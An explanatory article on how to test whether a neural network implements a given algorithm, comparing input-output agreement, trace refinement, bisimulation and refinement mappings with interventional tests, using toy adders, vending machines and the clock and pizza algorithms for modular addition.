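# Behavioral equivalence and interventional correspondence as tests of whether a neural network implements an algorithm

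## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

A neural network implements an algorithm when the steps inside the network correspond to the steps of the algorithm. Giving the same answers is not enough, because two procedures can agree on every answer but use different steps to compute it. Showing that the steps correspond is a central problem of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks as procedures a person can follow. The field draws its tools from computer science, which has long compared programs by their observable behavior, and from the theory of causation, which describes what happens when someone intervenes to change one part of a system.

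The problem exists because nobody writes down a neural network's procedure. A network is a long numerical calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic training process adjusts them until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the models learn their own strategies during training and that the developers cannot read those strategies off. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model, since they can follow every multiplication. However, a list of multiplications doesn't explain what the model is doing.

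### Functions and algorithms

A function here is a table that lists one output for each input. An algorithm is a procedure with named intermediate variables and a rule that computes each variable from earlier ones. Two small programs for adding three whole numbers a, b and c show the difference.

- P1 computes s = a + b, then returns s + c.
- P2 computes t = b + c, then returns a + t.

| Input (a, b, c) | s in P1 | Answer of P1 | t in P2 | Answer of P2 |
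|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 9 | 18 | 14 | 18 |

The answers match on these two inputs and on all others, because (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) for any whole numbers. P1 and P2 therefore have input-output agreement, meaning that they give the same final answer on every input in a stated set, here all triples of whole numbers. They compute the same function but are different algorithms, since on (4, 5, 9) P1 first computes 4 + 5 = 9, while P2 first computes 5 + 9 = 14.

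Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) opened *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with P1 as their example, asking how one could show that a network that correctly outputs x + y + z first adds x and y, then adds z to the result.

There is no agreed definition of "algorithm" that settles every case. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) leave the term's exact boundaries open and include Turing machines, Python programs and pseudocode. But they require that a procedure can be interpreted causally, as a set of variables that depend on one another and that someone could in principle set to other values. They therefore exclude recursive functions, a mathematical formalism that captures which functions are computable without specifying a mechanism.

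Algorithms also vary in how much detail they specify. Stochastic gradient descent, for example, is a general recipe for training networks. The Adam algorithm is a more specific version of it, and a Python program for Adam must specify still more, such as the size of each step. P1 likewise doesn't specify how to add a and b. A network could therefore implement P1 while containing a great deal that P1 doesn't specify, and two networks with quite different weights could both implement it.

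In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with the sorted numbers, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They coded each procedure by hand as a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and then generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same underlying procedure. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so the scores alone could not be used to group them by procedure. Comparing the networks' internal representations distinguished them much better. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the four sorting procedures averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting procedures.

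### The network as a chain of hidden states

A feed-forward network passes information in one direction, layer by layer. Its input first becomes a list of numbers, h₀. A fixed rule turns h₀ into a second list, h₁, another rule turns h₁ into h₂, and so on to the output. The lists between input and output are the hidden states. Each rule typically computes weighted sums of the numbers in the previous list, then applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With the weights fixed, the same input always produces the same hidden states and output.

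An *embedding* is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network uses to represent an input token. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small hand-built example whose inputs are shapes, with one pair of numbers representing "square", another "triangle" and a third "pentagon". A *logit* is the score the network gives to one possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Their shape network decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. It has one logit for True and one for False, and it answers True when the logit for True is larger.

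P1 and P2 translate almost directly into networks of this kind. The two networks here are illustrative and don't come from a published experiment. Each digit's embedding is the digit itself, so h₀ = (a, b, c). Network N1 has the hidden state h₁ = (a + b, c), and network N2 has h₁ = (a, b + c). Both then add the two numbers in h₁ to get a total y, and both give each candidate answer n the logit 2ny − n², which is largest when n equals y. On (1, 2, 3) the total is 6 in both networks, and the logits for 5, 6 and 7 are 35, 36 and 35, so both answer 6. N1 and N2 produce identical logits on every input, but their hidden states can differ. On (1, 2, 3), h₁ is (3, 3) in N1 and (1, 5) in N2.

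A chain like this is a deterministic causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define one as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. For a network, the variables are the individual numbers in the hidden states and the mechanisms are the layer rules. For P1, the variables are a, b, c, s and the answer. Because both are causal models, it is possible to ask whether one correctly describes the other. Behavior can also be treated as a minimal causal model, with one variable for the input, one for the output and nothing in between.

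A network run on a computer may not be perfectly deterministic, because computers store fractions and very large numbers with a limited number of digits, and the order in which a machine adds them can change the result slightly. In the network's mathematical definition, each hidden state has exactly one value for a given input.

### Observations and interventions

An *observation* is the part of a run that a test can use, such as the top answer, all the logits, or some of the internal values, and it limits what the test can show. On the input (1, 2, 3), a test that uses only the answer gives 6 for both P1 and P2. If the test also uses the intermediate variable, it gives 3 for one and 5 for the other.

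In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantify how much this choice can matter. They built two systems with random noise, one a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, and the other a feed-forward chain. At the moment of response, both systems had exactly the same probability of each output for each input. Trials that set the input and read the output at that moment therefore cannot distinguish the two systems, however many are run. Recording one interior unit gave expected odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four.

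Finding a value inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a third program computes s = a + b and t = b + c, returns a + t, and never uses s. A test that inspects internal values would find the correct s on every run, as it would in P1, even though s does not affect the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues raise this objection to probes, small models trained to read information out of hidden states. They construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, does not affect the output.

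An *intervention* distinguishes P1 from the program with the idle s. It sets an internal variable to a chosen value mid-run and lets the rest of the computation continue. In the causal model, this replaces the variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on anything before it. Setting s to 9 while P1 runs on (1, 2, 3) changes the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The same intervention on the program with the idle s leaves the answer at 6.

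Experiments of this sort are hard to do on brains or economies but routine on neural networks, because researchers can read and overwrite every number in a network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason.

### Two questions a test can ask

One way to test whether a network implements P1 is to run both on ordinary inputs and check whether their answers match. N1 and N2 both pass this test. Most evaluation in AI works this way. Trace refinement and bisimulation are formal versions of the test that compare whole sequences of observations instead of single answers.

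The other way is to change an internal value in both the algorithm and the network and check whether their outputs still match. P1 outputs 12 on (1, 2, 3) when s is set to 9. The first number of N1's hidden state corresponds to s, and setting it to 9 gives the same output, 9 + 3 = 12. Neither number in N2's hidden state corresponds to s. Setting the first to 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14, and setting the second to 9 gives 1 + 9 = 10. The two numbers together don't determine a + b either, since (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same hidden state (1, 5), although a + b is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second.

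A network and an algorithm have *interventional correspondence* when matched changes to their internal values lead to matching outputs. In causal abstraction, the theory that builds on this idea, researchers usually take the new value from a run on another input (an interchange intervention) rather than choosing it by hand.

The second question is harder to ask because it requires a guess about which part of the network represents each variable. The location is obvious in N1 but seldom in a trained network, so a failed test may mean only that the tester looked in the wrong place.

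Trained networks can give the same answers and still differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence so far is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the odd-or-even information, counting a group as sufficient if overwriting it redirected the output more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can have different internal arrangements. It is weaker evidence that they use different *algorithms*, since the same procedure could be spread over two units in one network and three in another. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work in which larger language models used more components for what seemed to be the same procedure.

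### Why the difference matters

For some purposes, the difference between N1 and N2 doesn't matter. There are only 1,000 triples of digits from 0 to 9, so anyone can test both networks on all of them. If nobody gives the networks other inputs or alters their internals, they are interchangeable as adding machines. Real systems rarely meet either condition. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that people see only a small sample of what a complex system does, and that the task they have in mind usually extends well beyond any list of cases they could write out. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab similarly say that behavioral evaluation can be highly informative, but that its limits appear when a model is used on inputs that differ from those in the test.

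On an ordinary computer, it is easy to find an untested input for which P1 and P2 give different outputs. Let a = 0.1, b = 10²⁰ and c = −10²⁰. The correct sum is 0.1. P1 first adds 0.1 to 10²⁰. The computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result to 10²⁰, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. P2 first adds 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, gets exactly 0, and returns 0.1. These numbers come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article by the AI company Thinking Machines on why large language models do not always give reproducible results. The computer handles small whole numbers exactly, so testing all 1,000 triples of digits would not have revealed the difference.

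Editing distinguishes the programs even on inputs that someone has already tested. For illustration, suppose an engineer believes that a network runs P1 and doubles its stored intermediate sum, expecting (1, 2, 3) to give 2 × 3 + 3 = 9. If the network actually runs P2, the answer is 1 + 2 × 5 = 11, so the engineer's mistaken belief, which was harmless until someone acted on it, leads to a wrong prediction.

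Knowing the algorithm can also help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who looks at a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares each pair and then compares the two results, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. We would have no reason to expect this if the child had memorized the answers. The proviso matters because the algorithm predicts the new answer only if the new input sets the right internal variable to the right value, which the algorithm itself doesn't guarantee. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an encouraging result from Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating causally meaningful variables inside language models helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a price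 comparison with the amounts in Turkish lira.

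## Trace refinement and bisimulation

Trace refinement and bisimulation come from process theory, the branch of computer science that studies how systems behave over time. A vending machine or a communication protocol keeps exchanging coins, goods or messages with its surroundings, so researchers needed a way to compare whole histories instead of final answers. Both criteria also apply to neural networks, but if a network is deterministic and an observer sees only its inputs and outputs, both reduce to something very close to input-output agreement.

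### Systems as states and labelled steps

A *labelled transition system* consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a list of possible steps. A step p –a→ q means that the system, when in state p, can perform action a and arrive in state q. A simple vending machine has two states and two steps:

- ready –coin→ paid
- paid –choc→ ready

The modeler decides what counts as an action, and this freedom matters a good deal for neural networks. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990), a survey of ways to compare processes, allows an action to be any activity that the modeler treats as a unit at a chosen level of detail, such as a falling domino or an assignment to a variable.

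A *trace* is the sequence of actions that a system performs up to some moment. Van Glabbeek pictures the system as a black box that displays its current action while an observer writes down what appears. The observer may stop at any time, so the traces of the machine above are ⟨⟩ (nothing has happened yet), ⟨coin⟩, ⟨coin, choc⟩, ⟨coin, choc, coin⟩ and so on. Two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same traces, a criterion that van Glabbeek credits to the computer scientist Tony Hoare.

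*Trace refinement* compares an implementation with a specification. The implementation refines the specification if every one of its traces is also a trace that the specification allows. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2007) give a specification with one clause for the machine's owner and one for its customers. The owner's clause is that the machine never gives out more chocolates than it has taken coins. The customers' clause is that it never takes a second coin while it still owes a chocolate. Together they require, at every moment,

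0 ≤ (coins so far) − (chocolates so far) ≤ 1.

The simple machine alternates between coins and chocolates, so the difference is always 0 or 1 and the machine meets the specification. A machine with the trace ⟨coin, coin⟩ does not meet it, because the difference after that trace is 2.

A broken machine that never does anything also meets it, because its only trace is ⟨⟩, for which the difference is 0. Trace refinement only excludes wrong actions, so a separate check has to establish that the system does something at all. This is rarely a worry for a feed-forward network, which always produces an answer. If the specification allows exactly one answer to each input, such a network refines it exactly when the two have input-output agreement. If the specification allows several answers, refinement is weaker than input-output agreement. For example, a network that answers 7 to the sum 1 + 2 + 3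 can refine the specification "give any answer within 1 of the correct sum".

### Two machines with the same traces

The usual example of what traces leave out is a pair of vending machines that sell tea and coffee. For simplicity, each machine serves one customer and then stops.

| Machine | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| V1 | start –coin→ paid; paid –tea→ done; paid –coffee→ done |
| V2 | start –coin→ tea-only; start –coin→ coffee-only; tea-only –tea→ done; coffee-only –coffee→ done |

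After taking a coin, V1 lets the customer choose tea or coffee. V2 enters one of two states when it takes the coin, one offering only tea and the other only coffee, and the customer can't influence which. Both machines have the same four traces: ⟨⟩, ⟨coin⟩, ⟨coin, tea⟩ and ⟨coin, coffee⟩. A log of past sales therefore couldn't distinguish them, although a customer who wants tea can always get it from V1 and sometimes can't get it from V2.

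*Bisimulation* distinguishes them by comparing what each machine can still do at every point. A bisimulation is a pairing of the states of two systems that meets three conditions:

1. It pairs the two starting states.
2. If it pairs p with q, and p can take a step p –a→ p′, then q can take some step q –a→ q′ with the same label, and the pairing includes p′ and q′.
3. The same holds with the roles of p and q exchanged.

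Two systems are bisimilar if such a pairing exists. Van Glabbeek credits the notion to David Park and cites Robin Milner's work for the theory of processes built on it.

V1 and V2 are not bisimilar. Any bisimulation must pair their starting states. V2 can take a coin and move to tea-only. V1 can match this only by taking a coin and moving to paid, so the bisimulation must also pair paid with tea-only. But V1 can serve coffee from paid and V2 cannot serve it from tea-only, which violates the condition.

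A bisimulation must match steps in both directions at every pair of states it relates. Park, in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, distinguishes this from *simulation*, where only one system has to match the other's steps. Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. In one of van Glabbeek's counterexamples, adapted here to vending machines, a sound machine takes a coin and then gives a chocolate. A faulty machine also takes a coin, but this leaves it either ready to give a chocolate or jammed. The sound machine can match every step of the faulty one, because a jammed machine takes no further steps. The faulty machine can match every step of the sound one by never jamming. However, the two simulations pair different states. A bisimulation would have to pair the jammed state with the sound machine's state after payment, but only the sound machine can then give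 a chocolate.

Many criteria lie between trace equivalence and bisimulation, and they correspond to observers with different powers. Van Glabbeek counts eleven in all, from trace equivalence, the most lenient, to bisimulation, the strictest. A later version of his paper, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, lists fifteen. One of the intermediate observers can block each action with a switch. If this observer blocks coffee and inserts a coin, V2 sometimes halts, but V1 never does. Van Glabbeek doesn't regard any of the criteria as the true one, since the right choice depends on how the system is used and on its surroundings.

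### Why the difference disappears for a feed-forward network

V2 differs from V1 because the same action, coin, can take it from one state to two different states. A system is *deterministic* if each action can lead from a given state to at most one next state. V1 is deterministic even though it offers a choice of drinks, because the customer makes the choice. Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, defends this usage on the grounds that such a system reacts in a fixed way to each outside stimulus.

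For deterministic systems, trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide. Park gives the result for finite automata, and Vaandrager called it well known in 1991. A short proof pairs any two states that have the same set of traces. Suppose that p and q are such a pair.

- If p can take a step p –a→ p′, then ⟨a⟩ is a trace of p. It is therefore also a trace of q, so q can take a step q –a→ q′.
- Any trace of p′ becomes a trace of p when a is put in front of it, and so it is a trace of q as well.
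- Because q is deterministic, every trace of q that begins with a passes through q′. The rest of the trace is therefore a trace of q′.
- The same argument works from q to p. Hence p′ and q′ have the same traces, and the pairing includes them too.

The third step fails for V2 because some of its traces that begin with a coin pass through tea-only and others through coffee-only.

A feed-forward network with fixed weights is deterministic. If an observer sees only its input and answer, each full run has two visible actions, "receive x" and "answer f(x)", where f is the function the network computes. Its traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨x⟩ and ⟨x, f(x)⟩ for every input x, which contain the same information as a table of inputs and answers. Two networks with the same table therefore have the same traces, and because both are deterministic, they are also bisimilar, so bisimulation adds nothing to input-output agreement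 here. Testing for bisimulation in other systems requires an observer who can return to the same point and try every continuation. Researchers can do this with a network by saving a hidden state and restarting from it, but every restart gives the same continuation.

Such a pairing gives little information about a program's internal computation. P1 computes (a + b) + c and P2 computes a + (b + c), so they have the same trace for every input triple, such as ⟨(1, 2, 3), 6⟩. A bisimulation can pair P1's state after it receives (1, 2, 3) with P2's state after it receives the same triple. It can also pair P1's state after (1, 2, 3) with P2's state after (4, 1, 1), because both programs then only have to output 6. At that point P1 holds s = 3 and c = 3, while P2 holds a = 4 and t = 2. The states match because the programs behave the same way from then on, and their contents need not be related.

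This argument assumes that the label identifies the whole input. Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021), in *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, note that a deterministic system can look non-deterministic to someone who cannot tell two of its states apart. An observer who sees only the first digit would find that P1 sometimes outputs 6 and sometimes 7 when that digit is 1, depending on the other two digits. With labels this coarse, two systems can again be trace equivalent without being bisimilar.

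### Sampled outputs

Language models usually sample each token at random, using probabilities computed from the logits. A plain set of traces records what can happen but not how often. Suppose one model answers 6 to (1, 2, 3) in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest, while another answers 6 in 60% of runs and 5 in the rest. Both models have the same possible traces, but their behavior is clearly not equivalent.

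Probabilistic versions of trace refinement also compare how often each trace occurs. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi, 2015) starts from labelled Markov chains, which are transition systems with a probability on each step, so every finite trace has a probability. In the paper's first example, the trace ⟨a, b, c⟩ takes three steps with probability 1/4 each, so its probability is 1/64. One chain refines another exactly when every trace has the same probability in both, and an efficient algorithm can check this for chains with finitely many states.

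The problem becomes harder when a controller can also make choices. Refinement then means that for every strategy in the first system, some strategy in the second gives the same trace probabilities. Fijalkow and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether refinement holds, even if the first system leaves the controller no choices. An efficient algorithm exists if the second system leaves the controller no choices.

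Sampling does not reveal the algorithm either. N1 and N2, the small networks built from P1 and P2, have identical logits on every input, so they also have identical sampling probabilities. Bisimulation also adds little for a model that generates text token by token, if its state depends only on the text so far. The visible text then determines the next state, so the argument for deterministic systems still applies when outputs are sampled. The argument would not apply if the model made a hidden random choice early and revealed the result only later, as V2 does with its drinks.

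### Making internal values observable

It would be wrong to conclude that these criteria can only ever apply to final answers. They apply to whatever carries a label, and a modeler is free to label internal values too. Suppose that P1 and P2 each display their intermediate sum before they answer. On (4, 5, 9) the traces are

- P1: ⟨(4, 5, 9), s = 9, 18⟩
- P2: ⟨(4, 5, 9), t = 14, 18⟩

and the programs are no longer trace equivalent. The names s and t are enough to separate them on every input. If the display shows only the number, the traces still differ except when a + b = b + c, which means when a = c. Among the 1,000 triples of digits this leaves 100 where the displays agree, such as (1, 2, 1), and 900 where they do not.

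Finer observations can also reveal which steps depend on others. Vaandrager considers deterministic systems in which several events can happen at the same time. If an observer records only the order of events, a system that performs a and b side by side produces the same records as one that performs them one after the other in either order, and the two systems are even bisimilar. But an observer who records when each event starts and ends could see a and b overlap in the first system, which is impossible in the second. Vaandrager proved that such observers can recover the whole causal structure of a deterministic system, meaning which events must precede others and which exclude one another.

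Observation alone reveals a lot about the order in which events can occur, but a network's layers already make that order clear. A researcher studying P1 wants to know whether the answer depends on the *value* of s, and a log of values is not enough to determine this.

The program with the idle s has a simple network version, which is again an illustration and not a published experiment. It is N2 with one extra neuron. Its hidden state is

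h₁ = (a, b + c, a + b),

and it answers with the sum of the first two numbers. The third number has an outgoing weight of zero, so the neuron is idle. Now label the third number "s" and make it observable.

| Input | Visible s in P1 | Visible s in the network | Answer of P1 | Answer of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 9) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |

The two also agree on every other input, because the value of a + b does not depend on where it is stored. They therefore have the same traces, and since both are deterministic, they are bisimilar even when s is observable.

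An intervention reveals the difference. Copying s = 9 from the run on (4, 5, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) changes P1's answer from 6 to 12. In the network, the same intervention changes the hidden state from (1, 5, 3) to (1, 5, 9), but the answer is still 6.

Bisimilarity doesn't rule this out, because a bisimulation only has to cover states that the systems reach on their own. With digits as inputs, the network never reaches (1, 5, 9) in an ordinary run. A first number of 1 and a third number of 9 would require b = 8, and then b + c would be at least 8, not 5. The bisimulation therefore doesn't have to cover what follows from that state unless writing a value into the neuron counts as one of the labelled actions.

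### Refinement mappings

If matching visible values is not enough, it seems natural to require a correspondence between the hidden states. A standard tool for this in software verification is the *refinement mapping*, a function that translates each state of the implementation into a state of the specification. It must send starting states to starting states, keep everything observable unchanged, and send each step of the implementation to a step that the specification allows or to no step at all. If such a function exists, every trace of the implementation is a trace of the specification, so an engineer can prove trace refinement one step at a time without reasoning about whole runs.

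A refinement mapping may not be evidence about a program's internal workings, even though it seems to be, and P1 and P2 show why. Suppose P1 is the specification, with its intermediate sum hidden again, and P2 is the implementation. After the first addition, P2 holds a and t, which the mapping has to turn into P1's s and c. But P2, like N2, holds (1, 5) on both (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), while s is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. A function cannot map the same state to two different values, so no refinement mapping exists for P2 as it stands.

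The usual remedy is to add an *auxiliary variable*, which records information about a run without influencing it. Let P2 keep a note of b in a new variable h that nothing else in the program uses. The mapping is then

s = a + h and c = t − h.

The state (1, 5) with h = 2 becomes s = 3 and c = 3, and with h = 3 it becomes s = 4 and c = 2. Every step of P2 now corresponds to a step of P1, so the proof succeeds. But P2 itself hasn't changed. It still adds b and c first, and a + b occurs only in the formula that the engineer wrote.

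In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991), Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport proved that this holds generally. Under certain technical conditions, whenever an implementation refines a specification, auxiliary variables can be added to the implementation so that a refinement mapping exists. These are history variables like h, which record the past, and prophecy variables, which predict the future. The conditions rule out, among other things, specifications in which infinitely many hidden states are consistent with the same finite stretch of visible behavior. An adder that stops after two steps and makes no random choices satisfies them. Under these conditions, the mere existence of a mapping proves no more about the implementation's internal workings than trace refinement does.

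The method is meant to prove that a system's external behavior is correct, so this is not a defect. Park proved a similar result in process theory. If the specification is a deterministic automaton, it allows all of the implementation's traces exactly when it can simulate the implementation. His result needs no auxiliary variables because a simulation is a relation, which can pair one state with several. For example, it can pair P2's state (1, 5) with both of the states that P1 might be in. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Process Semantics* (2013) has a counterpart for systems that need not be deterministic, in which trace inclusion becomes a simulation after the steps are suitably transformed.

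One could object to auxiliary variables and ask for a mapping from the unaltered hidden state. Such a mapping shows that the network has the information, but not that the network uses it. N1 has one, which reads s and c off the two hidden numbers, while N2 has none, for the same reason as P2. But the network with the idle neuron also has one, in which s is the third number and c is the first plus the second minus the third. On (1, 2, 3) this gives the correct values, s = 3 and c = 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. Intervention tests also have a problem when the choice of map is too free, since an alignment map with no restrictions on its form can nearly always be found.

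### The smallest machine with a given behavior

Another way to infer mechanism from behavior would be to look for the simplest machine that behaves in the observed way. Suppose a machine with a finite number of states reads a sequence of symbols and then accepts or rejects it. Two partial sequences are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always leads to the same verdict. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that the smallest deterministic machine with the same behavior has exactly one state for each class of equivalent sequences, and is unique apart from the names of its states.

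The smallest machine that can decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones has two states, because partial sequences fall into two equivalence classes, odd and even. For example, 1 and 111 are equivalent, since both are odd so far and any continuation affects them equally. A different machine could count the ones up to three and then start again from zero. It has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and answers "odd" in states 1 and 3, so its answers match those of the two-state machine on every sequence. The two machines are bisimilar, and merging the bisimilar states of the four-state machine, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, produces the two-state machine.

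Behavior therefore determines the smallest machine, but a system with that behavior may be running a larger one. The same two-state machine is the minimal description of all 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained on this task, provided the networks answer correctly on every sequence. Nobody could have predicted from that machine that the networks would differ in how many hidden units carry the odd-or-even information.

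The smallest machine that adds three digits depends on how the digits arrive. The theorem concerns machines that accept or reject, but the same reasoning works for machines that output an answer. If a machine reads a, then b, then c, the smallest one only has to store a + b after two digits. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6) lead to the same state because the answer will be 9 + c in both cases. By an illustrative count, this machine needs 1 state at the start, 10 after one digit, 19 after two and 28 after three, for a total of 58. A machine in the style of P2, which would store a and b separately until c arrives and then start by adding b + c, needs 100 states after two digits and 139 in total.

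The smallest machine therefore resembles P1 whether P1 or P2 is running. If the digits arrive in the opposite order, the smallest machine must store b + c and resembles P2. If all three arrive at once, as they do in N1 and N2, it needs only one state for each of the 28 possible totals and has no state for either intermediate sum. Inferring the algorithm from the smallest machine would therefore mean inferring it from the order of the input.

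### Merging neurons by bisimulation

Bisimulation also has a more practical use, making neural networks smaller. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts the idea from states to neurons. The aim is to help with formal verification, in which a program searches for a proof that, for instance, the outputs of a network in a self-driving car stay within a safe range. Such proofs require a great deal of computation for large networks, so it helps to replace the network with a smaller one that provably has the same outputs.

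The method divides the neurons of each layer into groups. Two neurons may share a group if they meet three conditions:

1. They have the same activation function, such as ReLU.
2. They have the same bias, which is the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum.
3. For each group in the previous layer, the weights that come in from that group have the same total for both neurons.

Prabhakar calls the total in the last condition the *pre-sum*. The individual weights may differ. In Prabhakar's worked example, neurons A and B form a group in the first hidden layer, and neurons C and D form a group in the second. C receives weights 1 and 3 from A and B, and D receives weights 2 and 2, so both have a pre-sum of 4.

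Equal totals are sufficient because the neurons in a group always have equal values. If A and B both have the value 5, they contribute 1 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 to C and 2 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 20 to D. Every other group that feeds into C and D also contributes equally to both. With equal biases and the same activation function, C and D therefore have equal values, and the argument repeats at the next layer. It starts at the input, where each number forms its own group, so neurons in the first hidden layer can share a group only if they have the same weight from each input.

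A and B are always equal, so one neuron can replace both, and another can replace C and D for the same reason. The weight between the two new neurons is the pre-sum, 4. Prabhakar proves that the reduced network gives exactly the same outputs as the original for every input, and describes an algorithm that finds the coarsest grouping, which gives the smallest network the method can produce.

Such exact matches are uncommon, and Prabhakar acknowledges that in many networks few neurons can be merged. A relaxed version therefore allows the biases and pre-sums within a group to differ by up to a small amount δ. The reduced network is then only approximately equivalent to the original, but Prabhakar bounds how far its outputs can deviate from the original's. A user can accept a larger deviation to get a smaller network and a faster proof.

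The method uses the weights, so it is more sensitive to a network's internal structure than a comparison of outputs is. The two hidden neurons of N1 compute a + b and c, and the method cannot merge them because their incoming weights differ. The same is true of the hidden neurons of N2. The method therefore cannot make either network smaller, and the two remain different even though they compute the same function. This function has no unique smallest network under the method, whereas the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees a unique smallest machine in the finite-machine case.

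The reduction does not remove the idle neuron either. The conditions for grouping neurons concern only incoming weights, and the neuron that stores a + b has different incoming weights than its two neighbors do. Its lack of influence on the answer does not affect the grouping.

The reduced network is also an unreliable guide to the effects of editing the original. Suppose we set A to 7 and leave B at 5. The pair now contributes 7 + 15 = 22 to C and 14 + 10 = 24 to D. The reduced network has one neuron in place of A and B and one in place of C and D, so it cannot represent the difference between A and B or the difference between their contributions to C and D.

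## The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition offers a more realistic pair of algorithms than the toy programs P1 and P2, because researchers proposed both as explanations of networks that had learned the task. The clock algorithm adds two angles, and the pizza algorithm averages two points. In their ideal form they give the same answers whenever the modulus is odd, but their intermediate values and logits differ. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that trained networks divide into these two kinds, but the mathematics of the two algorithms holds either way.

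Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p, the modulus. For example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on this task with p = 59. The inputs a and b and the answer c each range from 0 to 58, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs. The network outputs one logit for each of the 59 possible answers. It receives each number as a token, an arbitrary symbol without size or order, so it must learn any arithmetic structure in its embeddings and weights during training.

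After training, the embeddings usually lie on a circle. In the simplest description, the embedding of a is the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k, between 1 and p − 1, is the *frequency* of the circle. With p = 12, each number is 30 degrees past the previous one when k = 1, as on a clock face, and 150 degrees past it when k = 5. A circle suits modular addition because a and a + p, which are equal modulo p, fall on the same point. Two coordinates are a simplification, because the embeddings in the main experiments of Zhong and colleagues have 128, and the circle lies in one plane of that space.

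### The clock algorithm

The clock account comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the input pairs, and worked out from its weights and activations how it answered the rest. They named the procedure Fourier multiplication, and "clock" is the later name. It has three steps:

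1. Embed a and b as points at the angles wa and wb.
2. Find the point at the sum of the two angles, w(a + b).
3. Compare this point with the point for each possible answer c, and give c a higher logit the closer the two are.

The network has the coordinates of the points but not their angles. The second step therefore relies on the addition formulas of trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

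sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Every term on the right multiplies a coordinate of E_a by a coordinate of E_b. These products are the hardest part to compute, because a layer that takes weighted sums and applies ReLU does not multiply its inputs together. A transformer's attention mechanism can multiply them because it scales one token's vector by a number computed from the tokens.

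The logit for c then follows from one more formula of the same kind:

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

This step needs no further products of inputs, because cos wc and sin wc are constants that the network can store as weights. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, as 59 and 113 are, this happens only when c is the correct answer.

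### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues proposed the pizza algorithm to explain a transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, so that it could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. The algorithm starts from the same circle and takes the average of the two points, E_ab = (E_a + E_b)/2. The standard formulas for a sum of two cosines and a sum of two sines give

E_ab = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

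The average lies inside the circle. Its direction depends on a + b, and its distance from the center depends on a − b. The average is close to the rim when the two points are neighbors and close to the center when they are nearly opposite.

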